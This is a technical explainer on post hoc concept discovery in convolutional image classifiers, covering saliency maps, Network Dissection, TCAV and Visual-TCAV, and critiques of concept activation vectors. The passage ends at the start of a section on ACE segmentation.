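# Post hoc concept discovery in convolutional networks from attention-aligned image patches

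## Convolutional networks, saliency maps and concepts

Post hoc concept discovery is a group of techniques for finding which visual features a trained image classifier relies on. "Post hoc" means that the techniques are applied after training and don't change the network's weights. In this literature, a concept is a visual feature that recurs across images and that people can recognise, such as a wheel, smoke or stripes. A direction or a group of activations represents it inside the network. The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which assign a photograph a label such as "zebra" without showing whether the stripes, the mane or the grass behind the animal led to that label.

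A saliency map explains a convolutional network's output with a heatmap of the image regions that influence it. Researchers developed concept methods because they were dissatisfied with saliency maps, but several of these methods still use the same mathematics.

### From image to logits

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small square of weights, and slides every filter across the grid, multiplying the numbers that overlap and adding up the products. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write this for an image $\xi$ and a filter $F^{(v)}$ of $k$ by $k$ weights as

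$$A^{(v)}_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q=1}^{k} \xi_{i+p-1,\,j+q-1}\,F^{(v)}_{p,q}.$$

The grid of results is the filter's feature map, and each learned filter in a layer is a channel. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image, and the position of the response in the map shows where the edge was. The ReLU function then sets negative values to zero. Max pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block of cells. The next layer takes all the maps as input, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns earlier filters detected.

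After many such layers, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a stack of hundreds of maps, each 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells. The early layers respond to simple features like edges, and later layers respond to parts and then to objects. For example, *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) examined a face-recognition network in which the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top layers over the whole face.

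The last step turns the maps into class scores. VGG-16, an older design that still turns up in most experiments, passes them through several fully connected layers. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map $A^k$ by its mean over the $Z$ cells of the grid. The score for class $c$, called the logit, is then a weighted sum of these means:

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

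Averaging a map discards location, so a strong response in a corner produces the same logit as the same response in the middle. The softmax function then converts the logits of all classes into probabilities.

### Receptive fields

Each cell of a feature map depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The field widens with every layer. If layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ cells wide and moves them in steps of $s_l$ (the stride), the width of the field in pixels is

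$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

a formula that Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive for networks with a single path from input to output. Two layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 have a field 5 pixels wide; if the first layer moves in steps of 2, the width is 7. For full networks the numbers get large. Araujo and colleagues computed 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, while neighbouring cells of the final map stand for positions only 32 pixels apart. In the latter two, one cell can in principle draw on the entire photograph.

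In practice, a cell in a convolutional feature map draws mostly on the middle of its receptive field, since more paths lead to it from central pixels than from those at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels' influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian curve and is concentrated in only a fraction of the theoretical field. An active cell therefore corresponds to a region without a sharp border, and anyone cutting out "the patch the network responded to" has to decide how much of the surroundings to keep.

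### CAM, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the location lost in global average pooling is easy to recover. The two sums in the formula for the logit can change places. Adding over channels first leaves one number per cell,

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij},$$

and these numbers, added over all cells, give back the logit (apart from the constant $1/Z$). Stretched to the size of the image, $M_c$ is the class activation map, or CAM. It differs from class to class: on a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. The maps also located objects rather well for a network that had learned from image labels alone. With some tuning of how boxes were drawn, the error on the ImageNet localisation test was 37.1%,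 against 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network that had trained on boxes.

CAM works only when global average pooling comes directly before the output layer. For other designs, Zhou and colleagues removed layers and trained the network further, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map then explains the altered network, so it is less useful to someone using the original.

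Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the logit $y^c$ with respect to every cell of a feature map, that is, how fast the logit would change if the activation there changed slightly. The average of these gradients is the weight of the map, and the weighted maps are added up:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

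The ReLU drops cells that count against the class. Without it, the localisation error rose from about 60% to 75%. On a network with global average pooling, $\alpha^c_k$ equals the CAM weight up to the factor $1/Z$, so the two methods produce the same map. To check the maps against the network's behaviour, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images and recorded how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, higher than the 0.208 for CAM but low in absolute terms.

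Using one weight for a whole feature map can also make Grad-CAM highlight pixels that the network doesn't use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a VGG-like network in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. It still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly. On two sets of 100 pictures with animals both inside and above those rows, Grad-CAM highlighted the unused rows, and the map's norm within them was about 22% of its total norm. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, had zero norm there, but it blanked out too much, 61% of the image. The problem should be smaller for ResNet-50 and similar networks, where global average pooling feeds the output weights directly. The gradient is then the same in every cell of the last feature map, so averaging it loses no information.

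Gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$: it climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero although $x$ produced the entire change. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input $x$,

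$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

so that the contributions of all pixels sum to the difference between the two outputs. Several sets of axioms single this method out, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each of them fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

### Where, but not what

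Grad-CAM highlights a region of an image but doesn't identify which feature there the network responded to. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a highlighted cat's nose. The network may have responded to the nose, but the texture of the fur or the presence of whiskers would produce the same highlight.

At each cell the network has hundreds of activations, one per channel, and the formula multiplies each by its weight and adds the results into a single number. A nose channel with activation 2 and weight 1 contributes 2, the same as a fur channel with activation 4 and weight 0.5. The channels' separate contributions cannot be recovered from the sum, even with a sharper heatmap.

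Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from a search engine. The saliency maps highlighted what they called the "face / hairstyle", but didn't show which of the two features the network used. To conclude that the network had learned a gender stereotype, the researchers had to interpret the maps alongside its mistakes (female doctors labelled as nurses, male nurses as doctors) and a count of the training images, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses women. The conclusion was useful, because accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90% when the training set included more female doctors and male nurses.

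People are not reliable at judging from saliency maps which concept matters more to a network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested 50 people on this, using networks for which the more important of two concepts was approximately known. The participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar test with written prompts in place of human subjects. The maps did better in that test, with 71.67% correct for Grad-CAM and 65.83% for Integrated Gradients, against 98.33% for the paper's own concept method. So the maps may carry more information about which concept matters than the 50 people extracted, but a good part of it is missing.

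Saliency maps are also hard to use at scale because each one covers a single image. Kim and colleagues ask how important ears are to the class "cat" if they are bright in one cat picture's map and dim in another's. To answer that, someone would have to go through the pictures one at a time and tally the highlighted features, which they would have to name themselves because the maps don't provide names.

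### Two meanings of attention

Papers in this field often describe where a network "pays attention". The phrase refers to two different quantities, both unrelated to transformer self-attention.

One kind of attention map measures the strength of activation. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compute it by summing the absolute activations of all channels at each cell. The calculation doesn't depend on a class, so an image has one such map per layer. The other kind uses gradients. Zagoruyko and Komodakis use the gradient with respect to the input pixels, but Grad-CAM is more relevant to concept discovery. It weights the feature maps by their gradients for a chosen class, so it gives a different map for each class.

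The two can highlight opposite corners of an image. For example, a layer might have two channels and a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 has an activation of 8 at the top left and a weight of 0.1 for the class. Channel 2 has an activation of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of 1. All other activations are zero.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Average activation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
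| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Other two cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average activation is highest at the top left, while Grad-CAM is highest at the bottom right. For a second class with the weights swapped, Grad-CAM would be 8 at the top left and 0.3 at the bottom right, but the average activation would stay the same.

Strong activation is still informative. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that it tends to coincide with the objects in the picture, more so in more accurate networks. When they trained a small network to reproduce the activation maps of a larger one, its error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images, fell from 8.77% to 7.93%. But strong activation cannot establish that a region counts towards a given class. This matters for the method in Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, which cuts patches where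 the feature maps are active and calls this attention. In the example above, the method would select the top left corner, and only a separate importance score could show that the corner hardly matters.

### What a concept has to be

Concept methods try to identify what a model detects, which saliency maps leave out, and to do so for a whole class at once. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) describes concepts as patterns that the model has learned and that people can associate with visual attributes. A candidate concept can therefore fail because the model hasn't learned it or because people can't associate it with a visual attribute.

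Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, thought a precise definition too hard and listed requirements instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings. A single pixel fails; a group of pixels that shows a texture or a part of an object can pass.
- Coherency: examples of one concept look alike, and look different from examples of other concepts.
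- Importance: the class needs the concept, in the sense that its presence is necessary for a correct prediction.

They offered the list as a starting point, not a complete set, and it omits fidelity, meaning how well an explanation matches what the network computes. People can judge the first two requirements by looking at the patches alone, but patches that look alike may not correspond to anything the network treats as one thing. Later work therefore tests fidelity as well. The third requirement, as worded, is that a concept be necessary, which is more than most importance scores measure. Many measure only whether the logit would rise if the activations moved slightly towards the concept.

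The methods differ in four choices. The first is where the regions come from. A person may pick them, an algorithm may segment the image by colour and texture or cut crops at fixed sizes, or the method may select them using the network's own responses. The second is how to fit each region to the network's input. An irregular segment needs padding to fill a rectangle, and a crop may need stretching, so the activations may partly reflect the padding or the distortion. The third is how to group regions into concepts. A method may cluster their activations or use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations by the product of two smaller tables. Where people have already sorted the examples, a concept activation vector, which is a direction that separates them from random images, replaces grouping. The fourth is how to score a concept's importance. A method may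 use gradients, add up contributions to the logit, or remove the concept and record how far the logit falls.

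## Network Dissection, TCAV and Visual-TCAV: testing for concepts chosen by people

The simplest way to obtain a concept is to have a person name it. Someone who suspects that a network recognises zebras by their stripes can collect pictures of stripes, check whether the network responds to them, and then check whether that response raises the logit for "zebra". Network Dissection performs the first check on individual channels. TCAV and Visual-TCAV perform both checks using concept activation vectors (CAVs).

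### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared every channel of a network with labelled concepts. They merged five existing image datasets into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most of Broden's labels are masks that mark which pixels belong to the concept.

For each channel $k$, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives a binary mask $B_k(x)$ for image $x$. The overlap with the labelled mask $L_q(x)$ of a concept $q$ is the intersection over union,

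$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,q} = \frac{\sum_x |B_k(x)\cap L_q(x)|}{\sum_x |B_k(x)\cup L_q(x)|}.$$

The channel counts as a detector of the concept it overlaps most, if the overlap exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, because at 0.04, 96% of the area the two masks cover lies in only one of them. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters agreed with many of the labels, mainly in the late layers. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of the 256 channels had a meaning that people could agree on. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some mismatches arise because the labels come from a fixed list of words. For example, one channel that people described as "horizontal lines" was labelled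 "crosswalk". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also sorted the interpretable channels by type. The first layer had 36 channels for colours and 2 for objects, while the last had 12 and 114.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels match concepts better than other directions in activation space. They rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 channels with random mixtures of them, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated activations, accuracy was 51.7%, against 51.9% without rotation. So in this network, single channels match nameable concepts much better than random directions do, but the network could classify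 about as well if they didn't.

Network Dissection misses concepts that the network spreads over several channels. Finding that a channel's activations overlap with horses also doesn't show that the channel affects the prediction of any class.

### TCAV: from example pictures to a score

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) addresses both problems. Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of example pictures, which need not come from the network's training data. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough in some of their tests. The analyst also needs a set of random pictures and must choose a layer.

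The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the chosen layer's activations for each picture $x$ as a vector $a(x)$, with an entry for every channel at every cell. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the concept vectors from the random ones. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the CAV $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it that points toward the concept side.

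To find out whether the concept matters to class $c$, TCAV takes pictures of that class and computes for each one how fast the logit $y^c$ would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. This is the directional derivative

$$D(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{y^c(a(x)+\epsilon v)-y^c(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla y^c(a(x))\cdot v.$$

The gradient is the same one that Grad-CAM uses. Grad-CAM averages it within each channel, and TCAV projects it onto the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures $X_c$ with a positive derivative:

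$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x\in X_c : D(x)>0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the logit for nearly every picture, and a score near 0 that it almost never does. Analysts read 0.5 as no influence. The score is a single number for a whole class, but it depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Suppose that four zebra pictures have the following derivatives for three concepts:

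| Picture | Concept A | Concept B | Concept C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.01 |
| Mean derivative | 0.01 | 5 | 2.495 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A and B both score 1, although the logit responds 500 times as strongly to B. C scores the same as a neutral concept, even though its average effect is far larger than A's. Kim and colleagues knew that the score ignores the size of the effect, and they mention that one could use a different measure.

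The score is even coarser in some layers. In networks such as ResNet-50, where global average pooling feeds the output weights directly, the logit is a linear function of the last feature maps, so its gradient is the same for every picture. The derivative along a CAV is therefore also the same for every picture, and a single CAV trained on those maps can score only 0 or 1.

### The significance test and the first results

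A linear classifier will find some direction between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, and drop concepts that fail. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. The test checks whether a score is consistent, not whether the effect is large, so Concept A in the table would pass if its tiny derivative stayed positive in nearly every run.

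Many of the results on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 were expected. For example, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Other results suggested biases in the training data, such as the relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron". Arms mattered for dumbbells, consistent with an earlier finding that a network's synthetic picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

Agreement with expectations is weak evidence, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether it relied on the object or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the object's TCAV score was high in all of them. For cucumbers, networks trained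 with less reliable captions were more accurate on pictures without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the object.

TCAV also helped explain errors in a medical network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

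### Why more pictures don't always steady the score

Relying on signs also makes the score unstable. If a picture's derivative is close to zero, a slightly different set of random pictures can flip its sign, which changes whether the picture counts towards the score. Using more random pictures stabilises the CAV, but in the experiments of *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. The paper attributes this to pictures whose derivatives are so close to zero that even a tiny change in the CAV flips their sign.

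*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. Its score is the average of $\Phi(\alpha D(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, concept A in the table would score 0.504 and concept B almost exactly 1. With a very large $\alpha$, the score matches the original TCAV score.

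They also question averaging over many CAVs. With a fixed supply of pictures, training more CAVs leaves fewer pictures for each, which makes their directions noisier. Under a Gaussian model, they show that one CAV trained on all the pictures, with a suitable $\alpha$, has the same expected score as the average and no larger variance. Another choice of $\alpha$ turns the vote into the probability that the concept's true influence is positive. This answers TCAV's original question more dependably, but it still doesn't measure importance. At $\alpha = 1$, derivatives of 5 and 50 would both score about 1.

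### Visual-TCAV: how much, and where

De Santis, Campi and colleagues developed *Visual-TCAV* to estimate how much a concept contributes to a logit and to show where in the picture the network detects it. The method starts from the same two sets of pictures but trains no classifier. It averages the activations of the concept pictures, averages those of the random pictures, and subtracts. The result is a CAV with one entry per channel and cell. Since the position of the concept in the example pictures is irrelevant, the method then averages over the $Z$ cells of each channel:

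$$p_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar A^{k,\text{concept}}_{ij}-\bar A^{k,\text{random}}_{ij}\right).$$

This pooled CAV has one number per channel. It is large if the channel is more active on concept pictures than on random ones. Using these numbers as weights on the feature maps of a new picture gives the concept map,

$$M(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The formula is that of a class activation map with $p_k$ in place of the class weights, so the map shows where the concept is and is the same for every class. To make maps comparable between pictures, the method needs a fixed scale. For every example picture it takes the contraharmonic mean of the map, $\sum M^2/\sum M$, which favours large values. The median over the random pictures, $\ell$, becomes 0 on the new scale, and the median over the concept pictures, $u$, becomes 1:

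$$\hat M(i,j) = \frac{\min(\max(M(i,j),\ell),u)-\ell}{u-\ell}.$$

The importance to a class comes from Integrated Gradients, which the method applies to the feature maps instead of the pixels. The baseline is a set of feature maps that are zero everywhere:

$$G^k_{ij} = A^k_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y^c(\alpha A)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,d\alpha.$$

These values add up to $\Delta y^c = y^c(A)-y^c(0)$, the amount by which the picture's activations raise the logit above the baseline. Visual-TCAV drops the negative values and rescales the rest,

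$$\hat G^k_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(G^k_{ij})}{\sum \mathrm{ReLU}(G^k_{ij})}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\Delta y^c)}{\max_{c'}\mathrm{ReLU}(\Delta y^{c'})},$$

so that they sum to 1 for the class whose logit rises most and to less for the others. The pooled CAV also loses its negative entries, and division by its largest entry gives $\hat p_k$, between 0 and 1. The concept attribution combines the three parts:

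$$a = \sum_{i,j}\hat M(i,j)\sum_k \hat p_k\,\hat G^k_{ij}.$$

An activation therefore counts to the extent that it supports the class, belongs to a channel associated with the concept, and lies where the concept map is bright.

The two-channel example from the attention-map discussion shows how Visual-TCAV differs from TCAV. Channel 1 had an activation of 8 in one corner and a weight of 0.1 for the class, and channel 2 had an activation of 3 in the opposite corner and a weight of 1. With global average pooling, Integrated Gradients reduces to activation times weight (up to a constant), which gives 0.8 and 3, or 21% and 79% of the total. If the class's logit rises more than any other class's and the concept maps equal 1 at the active cells, a concept corresponding only to channel 1 has an attribution of 0.21, and one corresponding only to channel 2 has 0.79. TCAV would give both concepts a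 score of 1 because both weights are positive.

A third concept with $\hat p = (0.5, 1)$ would get 0.89. The three attributions add up to 1.89, so they are not shares of the prediction. De Santis and colleagues point this out, explaining that concepts like "car" and "wheel" overlap and that the same activations can count towards both.

To score a whole class, the method averages the attribution over many pictures, 200 in the paper's experiments. If only some pictures of the class contain the concept, as with pews in photographs of churches, the average covers only those pictures. The average then measures how much pews matter when present, not how often the network relies on them.

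Visual-TCAV's attributions for single pictures can help explain individual mistakes, which TCAV's class-wide score cannot do. When one network labelled an ox as a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. However, the normalisation removes evidence against a class. A TCAV score near 0 can indicate a negative influence, but Visual-TCAV gives values near zero both to concepts that count against a class and to irrelevant ones.

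The attributions depend little on the baseline or the number of example pictures. Replacing the zero baseline with average or random feature maps left the order of pictures nearly unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 at every depth. With 30 example pictures instead of 120 for "striped" or 75 for "steeple", the average error was below 0.01.

### The tag experiment

To check the attributions against a known answer, De Santis and colleagues used the same three classes as Kim and colleagues but replaced the captions with coloured tags. Each tag was a letter in a square of random size and position: a purple "Z" for zebras, a magenta "T" for taxis and a cyan "C" for cucumbers. They trained five small networks, each with six convolutional layers and global average pooling, on sets with tags on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures.

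They then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, with "Z" on taxis, "T" on cucumbers and "C" on zebras. A network should classify these correctly if it relies on the objects and fail if it relies on the tags, so its accuracy approximately measures which concept matters more.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis because of the "T". As accuracy on cucumbers dropped, the attribution of the cucumber itself also fell, while that of the "T" rose. For zebras, the attribution of the animal fell with accuracy, and that of the "C" rose. Every network except the one trained only on tagged pictures still classified taxis accurately, and the attribution of the taxi followed the same pattern.

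The network trained only on tagged pictures classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Two letters are enough to tell three classes apart. Visual-TCAV gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. An analyst who knew only how the training pictures were made would probably have guessed that all three tags mattered equally. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients didn't highlight the "Z" either, so this finding didn't require a concept method.

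TCAV did well on the network trained without tags, giving high scores to the objects and neutral or negative ones to the tags. On the other four networks, it gave high scores to both, even where accuracy had dropped sharply. Both the objects and the tags raised the logit, and the sign of the derivative shows only the direction of the effect. If the pooled values feed the output layer directly in these networks, the last layer was also the worst place to apply TCAV, because each CAV there could score only 0 or 1.

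In the test with written prompts, the language model GPT-5 answered questions about 60 of these pictures and the two extreme networks. Visual-TCAV scored far higher than the saliency maps, and the gap was widest for cucumbers, with 96.67% correct for Visual-TCAV, 60% for Grad-CAM and 51.67% for Integrated Gradients. But for Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 received a separate explanation for each concept, including its numerical attribution, and could answer by picking the larger number. For the other methods, it received one heatmap and had to judge the brightness. A "don't know" counted as wrong, and these made up 15% of the answers for Grad-CAM. The result confirms that Visual-TCAV puts the object and the tag in the right order, but the size of its lead is partly due to the test's format.

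Small networks with artificial tags are also easier to explain than ImageNet classifiers. For the larger networks, De Santis and colleagues used a deletion test. They gradually subtracted from the feature maps the component along the pooled CAV that exceeded its usual level in random images, and averaged the class logit over the removal. A lower average means that the concept mattered more. On ResNet50V2, the average was 14.23 for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first, 18.37 for the second and 18.87 for the third. The order was the same on VGG-16, but the agreement was weaker on Inception-v3, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The test supports the ranking of the directions, but it cannot establish that the direction called "striped" represents stripes, because the same vector defines both the score and the removal.

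### Directions that stand for something else

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a linear classifier can be accurate without its CAV representing the intended concept, which is a problem for both TCAV and Visual-TCAV. Researchers often take accuracy as proof that, for example, a direction separating horses from other pictures represents "horse". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on ResNet-50 activations from 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then collected pictures without horses that this classifier had labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to separate them from other pictures without horses, so its training set contained no horses at all.

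Across 148 concepts, classifiers of the second kind recognised the concept in new pictures with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", different objects found in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. A large part of an ordinary CAV may therefore represent the concept's usual surroundings.

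TCAV's significance test doesn't catch this error. If most of the horse pictures contain a meadow, the meadow will be there in all 500 runs, and the score will be consistent for the wrong reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using such classifiers only to form hypotheses, which must then be confirmed by intervening in the network or by other means. TCAV's derivative does measure an effect on the output, but it doesn't separate the effect of the horse from that of the meadow.

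Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring whether a CAV picks out the right region of a picture, and find better results for classifiers that disregard position and take the concept's location into account. Visual-TCAV's pooling also disregards position, and its concept map shows some errors. If the map for "horse" highlights the grass, the example pictures need replacing.

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, measured the influence of backgrounds directly. They used a relative of the CAV, a linear classifier trained on masks to decide whether each cell of the feature maps belongs to the concept. They pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and measured how well the classifier's mask still matched the object. The study covered more than 50 concepts and seven networks, some of them transformers.

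The match depended on the background, sometimes heavily. For trains, the overlap was 32.5% lower than average in front of machinery and 14.8% higher in front of fields. Machinery was difficult for almost every concept, perhaps because of its busy texture, so not all of the background's effect is a learned association. Other cases look more like learned associations, such as boats, for which the overlap was 14% above average at the waterside and 10.9% below it on roads. Schwalbe and colleagues stress the effects on roads because of self-driving cars, but these were often smaller, such as a loss of about 2% for red foxes.

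Schwalbe and colleagues found that training the classifiers on objects with random backgrounds made them clearly better on new backgrounds and only slightly worse on the original pictures. One new background per training picture was enough. If a weakness persists after such training, it may lie in the network itself and not in the example pictures. The study didn't test TCAV, but the CAVs that TCAV uses are probably no less vulnerable, because they learn from whole pictures, with no mask to separate the object from its background.

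### Directions that the classifier distorts

Even with perfect example pictures, the classifier can produce a wrong direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain that a classifier looks for the direction that best separates the two sets, which is generally not the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose that a layer has two activations, and that adding the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. The true direction is $(1, 0)$. Suppose further that both activations vary for unrelated reasons, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5. The second activation then carries information about the noise in the first, so the classifier can separate the sets better by subtracting some of it. The least-squares solution is proportional to

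$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the gradient of the logit is $(1, 3)$, the derivative is $1$ along the true direction but $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ along the classifier's direction, or about $-0.45$ after scaling the vector to length 1. If this gradient is typical of the class, the change of sign lowers the TCAV score from 1 to 0, even though the concept raises the class's logit.

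Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier, which predicts the label from the activations, with a regression that predicts each activation from the label. For two sets of pictures, the resulting CAV is the difference between their average activations, the same CAV that Visual-TCAV uses. In the example, it is $(1, 0)$.

They tested both kinds of CAV on pictures into which they had inserted a concept, so that they could compute its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, although the classifier separated the pictures better. For TCAV scores they used drawings of birds in which only one part, such as the wing or the beak, identified the class. The network had to use that part, so the score should be far from 0.5. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores of exactly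 0 or 1, while the classifiers' scores were less clear. On ResNet-18 every method gave scores of 0 or 1, possibly because the global average pooling after that network's last layer can force this result whatever the CAV.

The better direction also helped repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on skin photographs in which a timestamp identified some of the melanomas, then trained it further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. The share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% when the CAV was the difference of means, but only to 54% when it came from the best of four classifiers.

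Pahde and colleagues still consider classifiers better for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, since classifiers are designed to separate pictures. The difference of means also does not protect against misleading examples, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the horse pictures have more grass than the random ones, the result includes grass.

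### Only the concepts that someone thinks of

These corrections don't help with a concept that nobody tests. In the tag experiment, De Santis and colleagues knew about the letters because they had added them. An analyst who didn't know about them might have tested cucumbers, taxis and zebras, found low attributions in the network trained only on tagged pictures, and had no indication of what the network used instead. The attributions of different concepts overlap, so the analyst couldn't add them up to find how much of the prediction was still unexplained. Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts make an oversight less likely, but a channel that responds to something outside the list gets a low overlap or a label that only roughly fits.

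Some of what a classifier learns is hard to show in example pictures. The same network, for instance, recognised zebras by the absence of the letters "C" and "T". Testing for these letters could reveal that they count against "zebra", but only if the score keeps negative influences and someone already suspects them.

Automatic methods replace the analyst's list of concepts with regions taken from images of a class, but they still need a measure of importance. ACE clusters image segments and ranks the resulting concepts by TCAV score. ABC cuts patches where the feature maps are active and measures their importance with Visual-TCAV's attributions.

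## ACE: clustering image segments into concepts

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues in 2019, finds the concepts of a class without anyone naming them first. The method cuts photographs of one class into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations. Each group replaces the set of example pictures that a person would otherwise have to collect for TCAV. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-v3 and 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 50 training photographs per class.

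### Cutting photographs into segments

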